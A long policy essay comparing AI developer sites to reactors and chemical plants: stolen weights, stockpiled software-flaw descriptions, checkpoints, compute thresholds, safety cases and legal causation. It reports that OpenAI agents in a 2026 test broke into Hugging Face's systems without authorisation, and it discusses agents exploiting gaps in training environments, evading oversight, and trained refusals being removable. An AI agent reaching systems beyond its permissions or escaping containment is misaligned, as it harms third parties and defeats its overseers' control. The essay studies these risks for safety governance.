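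VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is sceptical of the whole project in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers had used only two of them. The maintainers of curl, a very common program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. VulnCheck also counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed list, while the 629 also includes patches that maintainers issued without replying. Neither number includes the repairs that companies such as Microsoft made to their own products.

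The curl result is a good reason to doubt the headline total. So is a comparison that Cornelißen passes on, in which the model rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The count of two exploited flaws is harder to interpret, because a flaw usually becomes public only when a patch exists or after a waiting period, and attackers ignore most published flaws. The dangerous flaws in the stock are the unpublished ones, which the 442 don't include.

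This stock is unusual because the flaws themselves are in software all over the world, where they existed before the model found them. Anthropic holds descriptions of where they are and how to trigger them, and the maintainers of 680 projects hold copies of the descriptions that concern them. The descriptions do nothing by themselves, and turning off Anthropic's computers would not fix the flaws. At an assumed ten kilobytes each, 38,000 descriptions come to 380 megabytes. The limit of one megabyte per second that would delay the theft of the model's weights by 12 days would delay the theft of these descriptions by about six minutes.

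The stock is easier to deal with than caesium in one respect, because a patch makes a stolen description of a flaw useless against every computer that installs it, even after the theft. Nobody can make escaped caesium harmless from a distance. Secrecy alone gives less protection than patching, because another model of similar ability could find the same flaws. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as good as Mythos within months.

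### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

A stock like this has leaked before. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and wrote a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. According to press reports at the time, the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft of the flaw only after learning that someone had taken its tools. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on the internet.

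On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, other people used it in a program called WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded payment. Each infected computer searched for others with the same flaw and infected them without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The spread slowed sharply when a security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

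NotPetya followed on 27 June. It got into companies through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside their networks using EternalBlue and stolen passwords, destroying data as it went. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall some 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

The NSA held the tool for years without a disaster of this kind. The harm came after a theft, a publication and two separate decisions to attack, so the case fits the view that a stored hazard harms people only through some further act. The need for further acts gave little protection, however, because the agency could not prevent those decisions or get the tool back, and the attackers needed only weeks.

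The number of flaws hardly mattered either, because the programs that used a single flaw could spread by themselves. Patched computers were in effect immune, but unpatched ones kept the reproduction number high. A list of flaws is therefore more like a laboratory's collection of viruses than a tank of caesium, since most entries would do little and a few could start an epidemic. One flaw on Anthropic's list lets an attacker run commands on a computer running FreeBSD without logging in, which is the kind of access EternalBlue gave. An epidemic there would be smaller because far fewer people use FreeBSD than Windows. The flaw has also already been published.

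The dates also show that a flaw can still be exploited after it has been "patched". Every WannaCry victim running a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported could already have installed the patch. Anthropic gives the same caveat about its count of 629 patches, which includes each patch as soon as maintainers issue it, whether or not anyone has installed it. A published patch can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can turn known flaws that are not yet widely patched into working attacks.

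The two stocks differ in two ways. The NSA had a tested weapon against the world's most common desktop system, while most of Anthropic's entries are unconfirmed suspicions about smaller programs. The NSA also kept its flaw secret to use it, whereas Anthropic is trying to get its flaws repaired, so a thief would find fewer worth using with each month of repairs.

### An unfinished training run

A partly trained model contains much of what a finished one does. The training software regularly saves the current weights in a "checkpoint" so that the run can resume after a fault. A full checkpoint also includes working figures from the training method, and commonly takes up around 12 bytes per weight. That would be nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Mistral Large 4. Someone who stole the checkpoint and had enough chips could continue the training from that point.

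A training run is easier to stop than a reactor. If the power fails, the developer loses the work since the last checkpoint, but nothing overheats. A run also cannot jump to a hundred times its normal rate, because the number of chips fixes its speed. Some laws use total computation as a threshold for regulation, but it measures work already done rather than anything stored that could escape.

But an unfinished model may lack restraints that the finished one has. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests fairly late, so an early checkpoint may not refuse anything. They also keep less restricted versions for testing. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the models OpenAI was testing in July 2026 included one it had not yet published, and that all of them had reduced refusals for cyberattacks. The missing restraints matter more for accidents at the site,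 where the model without them is running, than for theft. Anyone who holds a finished model's weights can usually remove its refusals with a little extra training.

The developer also does not know exactly what an unfinished model can do. It tests the model at intervals, and between tests the model may gain abilities that nobody has looked for. European law can count what a runaway chemical process might produce because a chemist can work it out from the ingredients, but no comparable calculation exists for a training run. The later stages of training also let the model use tools, so it may act before anyone has measured what it can do.

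So an unfinished run adds no new material to the site. It adds uncertainty about the weights, and agents that run with fewer restraints.

### The site beside a reactor core

A reactor core can cause harm without anyone deciding to, and it stays dangerous after shutdown. Nothing at the developer's site clearly has both properties on a large scale. Weights and descriptions of flaws survive a shutdown but do nothing unless someone uses them, while agents can act on their own but stop when the power is cut. Agents that had copied themselves elsewhere would come closest to having both.

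| | How much there is | Harmful unaided? | What lets it out | Does switching off end the danger? | Can anyone recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor core (Chernobyl) | 280 PBq of caesium-137, among much else | Yes, across borders | Overheating or an explosion that also breaks the barriers | No, decay heat continues | No |
| Batteries | About 70 tonnes of TNT equivalent at a one-gigawatt site | Yes, but only nearby | Fire | No, charged batteries can still burn | No, but the smoke soon disperses |
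| Weights | About a terabyte for a large model | No | Theft or publication | No, copies survive | No |
| Running capacity | About 30,000 agents at Anthropic | Depends on what the agents do | Connections to outside systems | Yes, unless agents have copied themselves elsewhere | Operators can stop agents but not undo their actions |
| Descriptions of unpatched flaws | 4,458 reported and unpatched, plus an unknown number unreported | No | Theft, a leak or rediscovery | No | No, but installed patches make them useless |
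| Unfinished training run | One model's checkpoints, up to about 13 terabytes each | Not in storage; while running, depends on what its agents do | Theft, or connections from the training environment | Yes for the run, no for stolen copies | Not after copying |

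## Whether the hazard of an AI model can be measured as a quantity

Regulators often decide how strictly to treat a hazardous site by how much dangerous material it holds. They can check the amount fairly easily, and they can classify the site before anyone has worked out how an accident there might happen. Lawmakers have tried to do something similar for AI by using the amount of computation that went into training, since model weights have no measure comparable to radioactivity.

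### Where a nuclear threshold comes from

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts sites into categories for emergency planning. Category I is for sites where an accident could cause severe radiation injuries off-site. In an older guide, the IAEA suggests that this category include reactors that produce more than 100 megawatts of heat and any store of recently used fuel that contains more than about 100 PBq of caesium-137. Reactors between 2 and 100 megawatts fall into category II, where neighbours might have to shelter or leave, and smaller ones into category III, where only people on the site would need protection.

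Category V is for places that may have to control contaminated food after an accident elsewhere, including in another country. Norway would belong in this category if the modelled fallout from Sellafield is roughly right, regardless of how much radioactive material it holds itself.

The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sets a threshold for each radioactive substance at American government sites. Category 2 covers sites where an accident could have significant consequences on the site beyond the immediate area. A site enters this category if it holds enough of a substance to give someone just under 300 metres away a dose of 1 rem, or 0.01 sieverts. That is about four years of natural background radiation.

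The threshold for caesium-137 follows from four numbers:

- 1 percent of the caesium gets into the air
- the passing cloud exposes the person to 10⁻⁴ becquerel-seconds per cubic metre for each becquerel in the air
- the person breathes 3.33 × 10⁻⁴ cubic metres a second
- each becquerel inhaled gives a dose of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ sieverts

Multiplying them gives the dose for each becquerel on the site:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ × 3.33 × 10⁻⁴ × 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ sieverts

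Dividing 0.01 sieverts by this gives 7.7 × 10¹⁴ becquerels, or 0.77 PBq, which matches the published threshold of 20,800 curies (an older unit). That amount weighs 239 grams, and the Chernobyl core held about 360 times as much.

The threshold for iodine-131 is 0.03 PBq, while the threshold for krypton-85, a gas that the body hardly absorbs, is 840 PBq. A becquerel of iodine therefore counts about 26 times as much as a becquerel of caesium, and a becquerel of krypton about a thousandth as much. If a site holds several substances, the analyst divides each amount by its own threshold and adds up the results. For example, a site with half the threshold amount of caesium and 60 percent of the threshold amount of iodine has a total of 1.1, so it is in Category 2.

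The department describes this as a simple screening step. A second step can account for the material's physical form. If an analyst showed that an accident could release only a ten-thousandth of the caesium in glass into the air, instead of a hundredth, the threshold would rise a hundredfold to 77 PBq. A store could then hold 42 of Sellafield's glass containers without reaching it.

The analyst cannot give such credit to filters, alarms or emergency pumps, and has to assume that every safeguard against the accident is missing. Two buildings count separately only if no single accident could involve both. A site whose stock varies is classified by the largest amount it will hold.

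### What Kletz's rule would have prevented

Trevor Kletz, a British chemist who advised the chemical company ICI on safety, argued in the 1970s that "what you don't have, can't leak". He thought companies put too much effort into controlling large stocks of hazardous chemicals and too little into doing without them.

In December 1984, a tank of methyl isocyanate leaked at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Water had entered the tank and started a reaction that heated the liquid until it escaped as vapour. The refrigeration was off, and the equipment for neutralising or burning the gas was out of service or far too small. At least 3,800 people died, and many estimates are much higher.

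Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate that the plant made in one step and used up in a later one. The tank held about 40 tonnes of it because storing it was convenient. Chemists could make the same pesticide by combining the raw materials in a different order, without producing any methyl isocyanate. After the disaster, some companies that still needed the chemical started making it only as fast as they used it.

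The Seveso directive, the European law on chemical plants, now puts a site in its stricter tier if it holds 0.15 tonnes of methyl isocyanate. The tank at Bhopal held more than 250 times that. Under this threshold, the plant would have been classed as extremely hazardous even if no one had foreseen that water would get into the tank.

But a list of the factory's contents would have given little warning of the accident that gave the directive its name. In 1976, a chemical reactor near Seveso, Italy, overheated and spread dioxin over nearby towns. The factory kept no stock of dioxin, and most of what escaped formed during the runaway reaction. This is the reason for counting what a process could generate if it went out of control.

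Kletz's rule does apply to some of what an AI developer holds. Old checkpoints, descriptions of software flaws and versions of a model with reduced refusals are a bit like the methyl isocyanate, because customers never need them. A developer can delete them after use, or make them only when a test requires it. It can also exclude some dangerous material, such as detailed work on making viruses more infectious, from its training text.

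The rule is much less useful for a model's general abilities. The skill that finds a flaw in a bank's software also lets a customer repair it. Such skills are a large part of what the developer sells, whereas the dangerous substance at Bhopal was an intermediate used to make the product.

### Computation as a substitute for inventory

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For most language models, it comes to about six operations for each weight and each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion fragments therefore takes

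6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before the run starts, just as an engineer can calculate how much caesium a reactor will build up. Several laws use the amount of training computation to decide which models need special attention.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
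| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶, with most duties only for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents; send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10²⁶, with a similar revenue test | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |

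None of these laws bans a model for exceeding the threshold or requires the developer to get permission to train it. In the European law, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption that a model could cause serious risks across the EU. The developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one that could cause such risks.

### The same computation buys more each year

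The harm a becquerel of caesium-137 can do in the body doesn't change from year to year, but a given amount of computation produces a more capable model each year because developers find better training methods and data. Published estimates of the improvement range from about three to 60 times a year, partly because researchers measure different things. Some average the gains in basic training methods over a decade, while others look at how much less computation newer models have needed to match a particular older one.

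Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The amount needed to train an equally capable model later would be:

| Time from now | If efficiency triples each year | If it rises 60 times each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |

The same ability would fall below the European threshold after a little over two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. Caesium's radioactivity falls predictably, by only 2 percent a year.

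Training compute can also misrank models that exist at the same time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, judges that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the company's earlier and less capable GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered only the weaker model.

The compute thresholds in these laws also count every operation the same, whether the model is learning to translate novels or to break into computers. The Department of Energy, by contrast, has a separate figure for each of hundreds of substances. The 2023 American executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, was slightly better because it set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for other models.

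People who defend compute thresholds reply that they were meant as a first filter, not as a measure of harm. The filter is supposed to pick out the few models that deserve expensive testing and leave thousands of small developers alone. Computation suits this purpose because it is known in advance, costs a lot of money and is hard to hide completely.

This is a good reply, and nuclear practice supports it. The American categories also begin with a crude screen, and the IAEA's 100-megawatt line uses a reactor's power as a rough guide to what is in its core. A site that holds less than 2.3 TBq of caesium-137 and nothing else radioactive falls below the department's lowest category and needs no further classification. That is reasonable, because the small quantity limits the harm. But a small amount of training compute does not limit the harm a model can do in the same way, particularly if the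 model learned from the answers of a much stronger one.

Leading developers keep using more computation, so most of their new models will stay above a fixed threshold even as efficiency improves. Later models that match their capabilities with less computation will tend to fall below it. The threshold is therefore probably an adequate filter for the danger of an accident at a frontier developer, provided that somebody examines the models above it more closely.

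### Thresholds for what a model can do

The closer look usually means testing for particular dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, found that three developers' policies included tests during training, before deployment and afterwards, and set conditions for halting development if safeguards were not good enough.

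OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model is at the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

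Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help with making weapons of known kinds, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

These thresholds are closer to what people worry about. A model that can break into hardened systems is dangerous however little computation it took to train, and GPT-5 would not have counted as less of a concern than GPT-4.5 just because its training used less computation. But the thresholds are not quantities in the way that 0.77 PBq is, because developers have no unit of ability for adding up two models or calculating that a model is at 40 percent of CB-2. Someone has to run tests, decide what counts as "significant" help and judge whether the model gives it.

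The results also depend on how hard the testers try. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team can draw out a model's full abilities the way the internet will after deployment, so developers should leave a margin when they set thresholds. Better tools or more time on a problem can also raise a model's score without any change to its weights. By contrast, weighing the methyl isocyanate in a tank twice gives roughly the same result.

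The bigger problem for safety during training is that nobody can reliably calculate a model's abilities in advance, and they can't be tested until there is a model to test. Compute is known beforehand, but it indicates little about danger compared with a capability test. Developers can combine the two by using compute to decide when to test. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, planned a new round of tests at least every time "effective" compute (computation adjusted for better methods) doubled. A model could still gain an ability just after one round and use it before the next.

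### One model under two names

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Whether they are equally hazardous depends on whether the measure of hazard includes safeguards.

Under the rules for American nuclear sites, filters would mostly not change an AI model's hazard category, because the analyst has to ask what the model could do without them. Fable and Mythos would therefore go into the same category. The distinction between hazard and risk supports this. The two models have the same hazard, but an ordinary customer may be much less likely to get serious harm out of one than the other.

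Those rules do give credit for the form of the material, so caesium in glass counts for less than caesium in liquid. A model that has learned to refuse might deserve similar credit, but this depends on the safeguard. A separate program that reads requests and blocks some of them is clearly a filter, and it does nothing once someone has the weights. Refusals trained into the weights do travel with the file, but a thief can usually remove them, so they would earn little credit, as would glass that could easily be turned back into liquid.

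The name on the product makes no difference to the risk from theft. For accidents inside the developer, the relevant version is the one the staff are running, which may have fewer safeguards than either product. The two names are most useful for knowing what customers can do. A safety rule that applied only to the version on sale would classify the site by that version's filters.

### Which laws apply before publication

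The EU AI Act mainly regulates products, and it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. For the most capable models, however, developers must assess risks over the model's whole life, which the European Commission considers to begin at the start of the main training run. This duty applies only to models that the developer places on the European market, so the act may never cover a model that a company trains and uses only for its own research.

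California's law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model above the threshold. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of these risks. The final version of New York's law closely follows California's.

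In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to the Californian and European rules. The framework covers the models that OpenAI offers to outsiders. It covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It would cover an agent that disabled its monitoring, but it is less clear that the framework would cover one that followed its instructions on a network that engineers had connected to the wrong place. OpenAI says that its voluntary Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law currently requires.

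The laws now apply before a model is published, but at that stage they mainly require planning, assessment and reporting. A Californian developer could describe its internal risks honestly, submit its summary and start the next training run the same day.

### Making the case before the run starts

A nuclear operator faces a stronger requirement. In the United States, the operator of a new reactor can't load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that the plant meets its acceptance criteria. Britain requires the operator to have a written safety case and keep it up to date for as long as the plant exists.

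*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The operator has to show why the plant is safe rather than wait for a regulator to prove it unsafe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI and covers decisions to develop a system (designing, training and fine-tuning it and adding safeguards) as well as decisions to deploy it.

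In September 2026, after its agents had reached outside systems that were off limits to them, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before any further frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which the model attempts tasks and often acts in a software environment for the first time, so the check would come much earlier than publication.

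The timing resembles nuclear practice. Nearly all of a reactor's dangerous material forms after it starts, so the regulator asks for the safety argument while there is still very little to escape. An AI developer would make its argument somewhat later in the process, because the model already exists before a reinforcement-learning run and may already be dangerous.

A reactor operator can state how much caesium and decay heat the core will produce, then show that the cooling and the containment building can cope with them. An AI developer can't state the hazard in advance, because it doesn't know what the model will be able to do by the end of the training run. It could try to show that the model will remain too weak to cause serious harm, but this argument gets harder to believe with each generation and can hardly be made for a model already at the Critical level.

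The remaining argument is containment, for which the developer would have to show that the training environment has no route to outside systems, that someone would notice an attempt to find one, and that the developer could stop the run in time. Nuclear sites are classified by their largest stock, and by the same rule the safety case should assume the most capable model that the run could plausibly produce, rather than the one that exists on the first day. Operators also bring new reactors up to full power in stages, with tests at each stage. A developer could similarly pause the run at agreed points and continue only if the model is still within what the safety case allowed for.

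Containing an AI agent may be harder than containing radioactive material such as caesium. Radioactive material escapes if heat or pressure breaches its barrier, and engineers can calculate how much of either the barrier will withstand. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing its task by any means that works, which can include finding a gap in the environment that the designers overlooked. The fact that a barrier contained last month's model is therefore only modest evidence that it will contain this month's.

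The value of a safety case also depends on who can reject it. A nuclear operator cannot legally load fuel without the regulator's approval, so the work stops if the regulator finds the safety case unconvincing. For AI, none of the three laws lets an outside body refuse a training run, and a developer that judges its own safety case has a strong commercial incentive to accept it.

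## Whether AI harm always needs a further act

Asking a developer for a safety case before a training run makes sense only if the run could do serious harm before anyone outside the company uses the model. Under step 2 of the three-step argument, it could not, because a model harms nobody until someone or something acts. Whether step 2 is true depends on what counts as an act and who or what may carry it out.

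### The case for step 2

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have done most to develop the view behind step 2. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as a tool people can control without drastic new policies. They argue that better AI methods have little effect until companies turn them into products and people change how they work to use them, and that each of these stages takes time. In a guide published that September in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed."

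Their earlier essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) explains why they think so. A criminal might ask a model for an email telling an office worker to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. Thousands of legitimate emails contain the same request. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model is never given, so the model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write any emails. Biological weapons raise a similar problem. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, grow the organism without killing it or catching it, and spread it, and most of their questions along the way would be about ordinary biology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners that block dangerous links no matter who wrote the message.

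This claim is stronger than the observation that a file of weights is inert, because it also covers a model that is answering questions. The answers become harmful only when somebody combines them with things the developer doesn't hold.

An attack that requires many steps also gives defenders many chances to stop it. If an attack needs five further steps and defenders block each one half the time, only one attempt in 32 succeeds. That is good protection against attempts that take months and a laboratory, but not against those that need little time or equipment, because the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96 percent.

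The chain from capability to impact is also shorter for harm than for benefit. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that many bottlenecks lie between what AI can do and its impacts, especially for anyone trying to put it to good use across the economy. A criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy regulators, as a hospital does. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares.

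Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote the 2024 essay mainly about misuse, and they thought its argument applied less strongly to accidents. The three-step argument is about accidents, so someone who uses the phishing example to show that an accident at a developer can't do great harm is relying on the essay where they were least sure of it.

### Software and the system around it

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long held a similar view of all software. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its machines, operators and managers. Software cannot burn or poison anyone by itself, but it contributes to a loss when it controls something that can, or misinforms the people who control it.

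Leveson and Turner investigated a clear example, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. One cause was a software fault that appeared when an operator corrected the settings quickly. The older Therac-20 had the same fault in its software, but there the fault only blew fuses, because separate electrical circuits stopped the beam if the settings were wrong. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

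Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are at their worst. At a chemical plant, for example, the hazard is toxic gas leaving the site. The designer can't control whether the wind is blowing towards a town, so has to assume that it is. *Engineering a safer world*, a LessWrong essay named after Leveson's book, recommends this way of thinking partly because it is relevant to loss of control.

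Under this definition, weights on a disk in a locked room are not a hazard, but a state in which an outsider could copy them would be. An agent that can reach computers it has no permission to use is a hazard even if those computers all turn out to be secure, because the developer can't control how well other people protect their systems.

Leveson's view therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the importance of context, but it does not support waiting until publication to assess a model. A training environment where a model has tools and a network connection is already a system that can cause a loss. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the traditional approach, in which engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" work on frontier models considers what a model might do in any setting,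 such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A model in training falls between the two, because it has no customers yet but already runs on particular computers with particular permissions, which engineers could examine as closely as they examine a road.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, accepts that many protections belong in the surrounding system but argues that some belong in the model. That seems right for agents. An agent can find a gap in a test network only if the engineers who built it left one, but whether the agent looks for a gap depends partly on how its developer trained it.

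### Three meanings of "a further act"

Step 2 could be making any of these claims:

- **A human choice:** a person has to make a harmful decision at some point between the model and the victims.
- **Any action:** someone or something has to act, and this could be the model itself.
- **A vulnerable target:** there has to be a person or system at the other end that the act can hurt.

The differences between the claims are clearest when each is applied to a user who sends a model-written email to steal passwords, an agent with internet access, and model weights on a disconnected disk.

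| Claim | Misused answer | Agent with network access | Weights on a disconnected disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs a human choice | True | False | True |
| Harm needs some action | True | True, but the agent can supply it | True |
| Harm needs a vulnerable target | True | True | True |

Only the claim about human choice would make a developer's site safer than a reactor. It is clearly true of the email, because the user picks the victims, adds the attachment and presses "send". It is also true of the disk, because stored weights do nothing on their own.

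AI harm does not always need a further human act, because agents can act on their own. In July 2026, during a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had decided that they should.

A defender can make the narrower claim that no catastrophe can happen without a human choice. The July incident does not contradict this, because the harm was fairly small. But the reason for believing it would have to be that today's agents are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or that outside systems are strong enough to withstand them. Both could change with the next model, whereas the original argument was supposed to hold however capable the model was.

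Engineers chose to start the agents, but operators also choose to start a reactor, and nobody concludes from this that reactors are harmless until someone acts. A choice protects the victims only if the person making it can foresee the harm and might refuse. An engineer who starts one more agent at a company that runs thousands has little reason to expect that this one will attack somebody.

Harm needs some action in all three cases, which is probably why step 2 sounds obvious. This requirement offers very little reassurance. If any event counts as an action, so does a valve sticking open, and reactor accidents need actions too. If an action has to be directed at a goal, an agent differs from a valve, but it can still act without anyone else's help.

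AI harm needs a vulnerable target, as does harm from anything else. The 1977 influenza needed people without immunity, and the caesium in Norway needed pastures that could not bind it. Recognizing this need is still useful because people can often make the target less vulnerable, for example by patching a computer.

### Wind, rain and milk

Harm from a reactor also depends on several events after the accident. Iodine-131 from Chernobyl reached children mainly through milk. Wind carried the iodine, rain washed it onto grass, cows ate the grass, farmers milked the cows, and parents gave the milk to their children. The last two steps are human actions, and people could have interrupted the chain at several points.

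After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Polish authorities restricted fresh milk and gave ordinary iodine to more than ten million children, which fills the thyroid so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind. A dairy can also turn contaminated milk into cheese and store it until the iodine-131 has decayed. Many families in the most contaminated parts of the Soviet Union got no warning in time. Thousands of people who were children there at the time later developed thyroid cancer, many of them because of the milk they had drunk.

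If a "further act" is any later event that somebody could have prevented, the contents of a reactor core also need further acts to cause harm. Defenders of step 2 have to explain why a criminal sending an email counts as a further act but a parent pouring a glass of contaminated milk does not.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who throws a lit cigarette into the bracken at the edge of a forest. A light breeze fans the flames, and the forest burns down. The man caused the fire, even though it would not have spread without the breeze. But if the flames are about to go out when a second man, acting on his own, deliberately pours petrol on them, then the second man caused the forest fire.

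Hart and Honoré argue that ordinary natural events do not break the connection between an act and its result, but that a free, deliberate and informed human act, which lawyers call an intervening act, usually does. An extraordinary coincidence can also break the connection, as when a man knocks someone down and a falling tree happens to kill the victim where he lies.

A later human act does not break the causal connection between the original act and the harm if the person had no real choice or did not know what was happening. In *Scott v Shepherd*, an English case of 1773, Shepherd threw a lit firework into a covered market. It landed near a man who threw it away to protect himself and the goods on the stall. A stallholder then did the same, and the firework exploded in Scott's face and blinded him in one eye. The court held Shepherd responsible because the other two had acted only to get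 rid of the danger he had created.

By the same reasoning, the harm from the milk still traces back to the reactor, because wind and rain are natural events and the parents did not know the milk was contaminated. The criminal who sends the phishing email knows what he is doing, so his act is an intervening one. Step 2 therefore has a principled basis when a person deliberately misuses a model.

This principle has limits, even in law. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left his customer's house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole her jewellery. The thief's act was free and informed, but the court held the decorator liable because he should have guarded against theft. A developer that lets a thief copy its weights is in much the same position.

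Hart and Honoré were also describing how people assign responsibility, which is different from predicting harm. The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya chose freely, but their freedom to choose did not protect their victims.

### Which side an agent's action falls on

An AI agent's action is hard to place in this scheme. It can look deliberate, since an agent can write a plan, try one route and switch to another when the first fails. It is much less clear whether the action is also free and informed. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that the July incident had revived the debate about how far agents can act on their own.

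Several critics of OpenAI think this question has received too much attention. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to work at OpenAI, argues that the company neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the break-in. She thinks OpenAI benefits from presenting its models as having autonomy or intent that they lack, because this shifts blame away from the company. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, also rejects the idea that the AI "went rogue" and fears that hype will lead regulators to the wrong remedies. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

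If these critics are right, an AI agent's action is not a choice, so it can't be an intervening act. The harm then traces back to the developer, just as a forest fire traces back to the man with the cigarette even though a breeze spread the flames. This supports Khlaaf's case against OpenAI but weakens step 2, which requires some choice to come between the model and the harm to the victims.

If the critics are wrong and agents do make choices, the choice is the model's, and nobody outside the developer has had a chance to refuse. The claim that harm needs a human choice therefore fails whether or not agents have intentions.

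The law on dangerous animals offers a closer comparison than the breeze or the man with the petrol. An escaped tiger hunts, and in some sense selects its victim, but no court would accept that the tiger's decision relieves its keeper of responsibility. Under English common law, the keeper of a wild animal had to pay for the harm it did after an escape, even if the keeper had been careful. An AI agent differs from a tiger in many ways, including that it works on instructions people have written. But those instructions give its operator more influence over what it does, so this difference is not a good reason to hold the operator less responsible.

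The comparison also shows why publication does not always bring in an intervening act. A criminal who uses an agent to attack a bank makes a free and informed choice. But suppose an ordinary customer asks an agent to fix a slow website, and the agent breaks into another company's server to do it. The customer did not know this would happen, just as the parents did not know about the iodine. Here, too, the harm traces back at least partly to whoever built the agent.

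Narayanan and Kapoor changed part of their July position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, which fits the view that an agent's action is not an intervening act.

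They keep the rest of the framework. They regard cyberattacks as unusual because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they want separate defences against other dangers, such as biological ones. So they no longer rely on a further human choice for hacking, but they do not treat a rogue agent as a catastrophe in itself. This division seems sensible for now, because someone still has to handle the materials for a biological weapon, while a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers.

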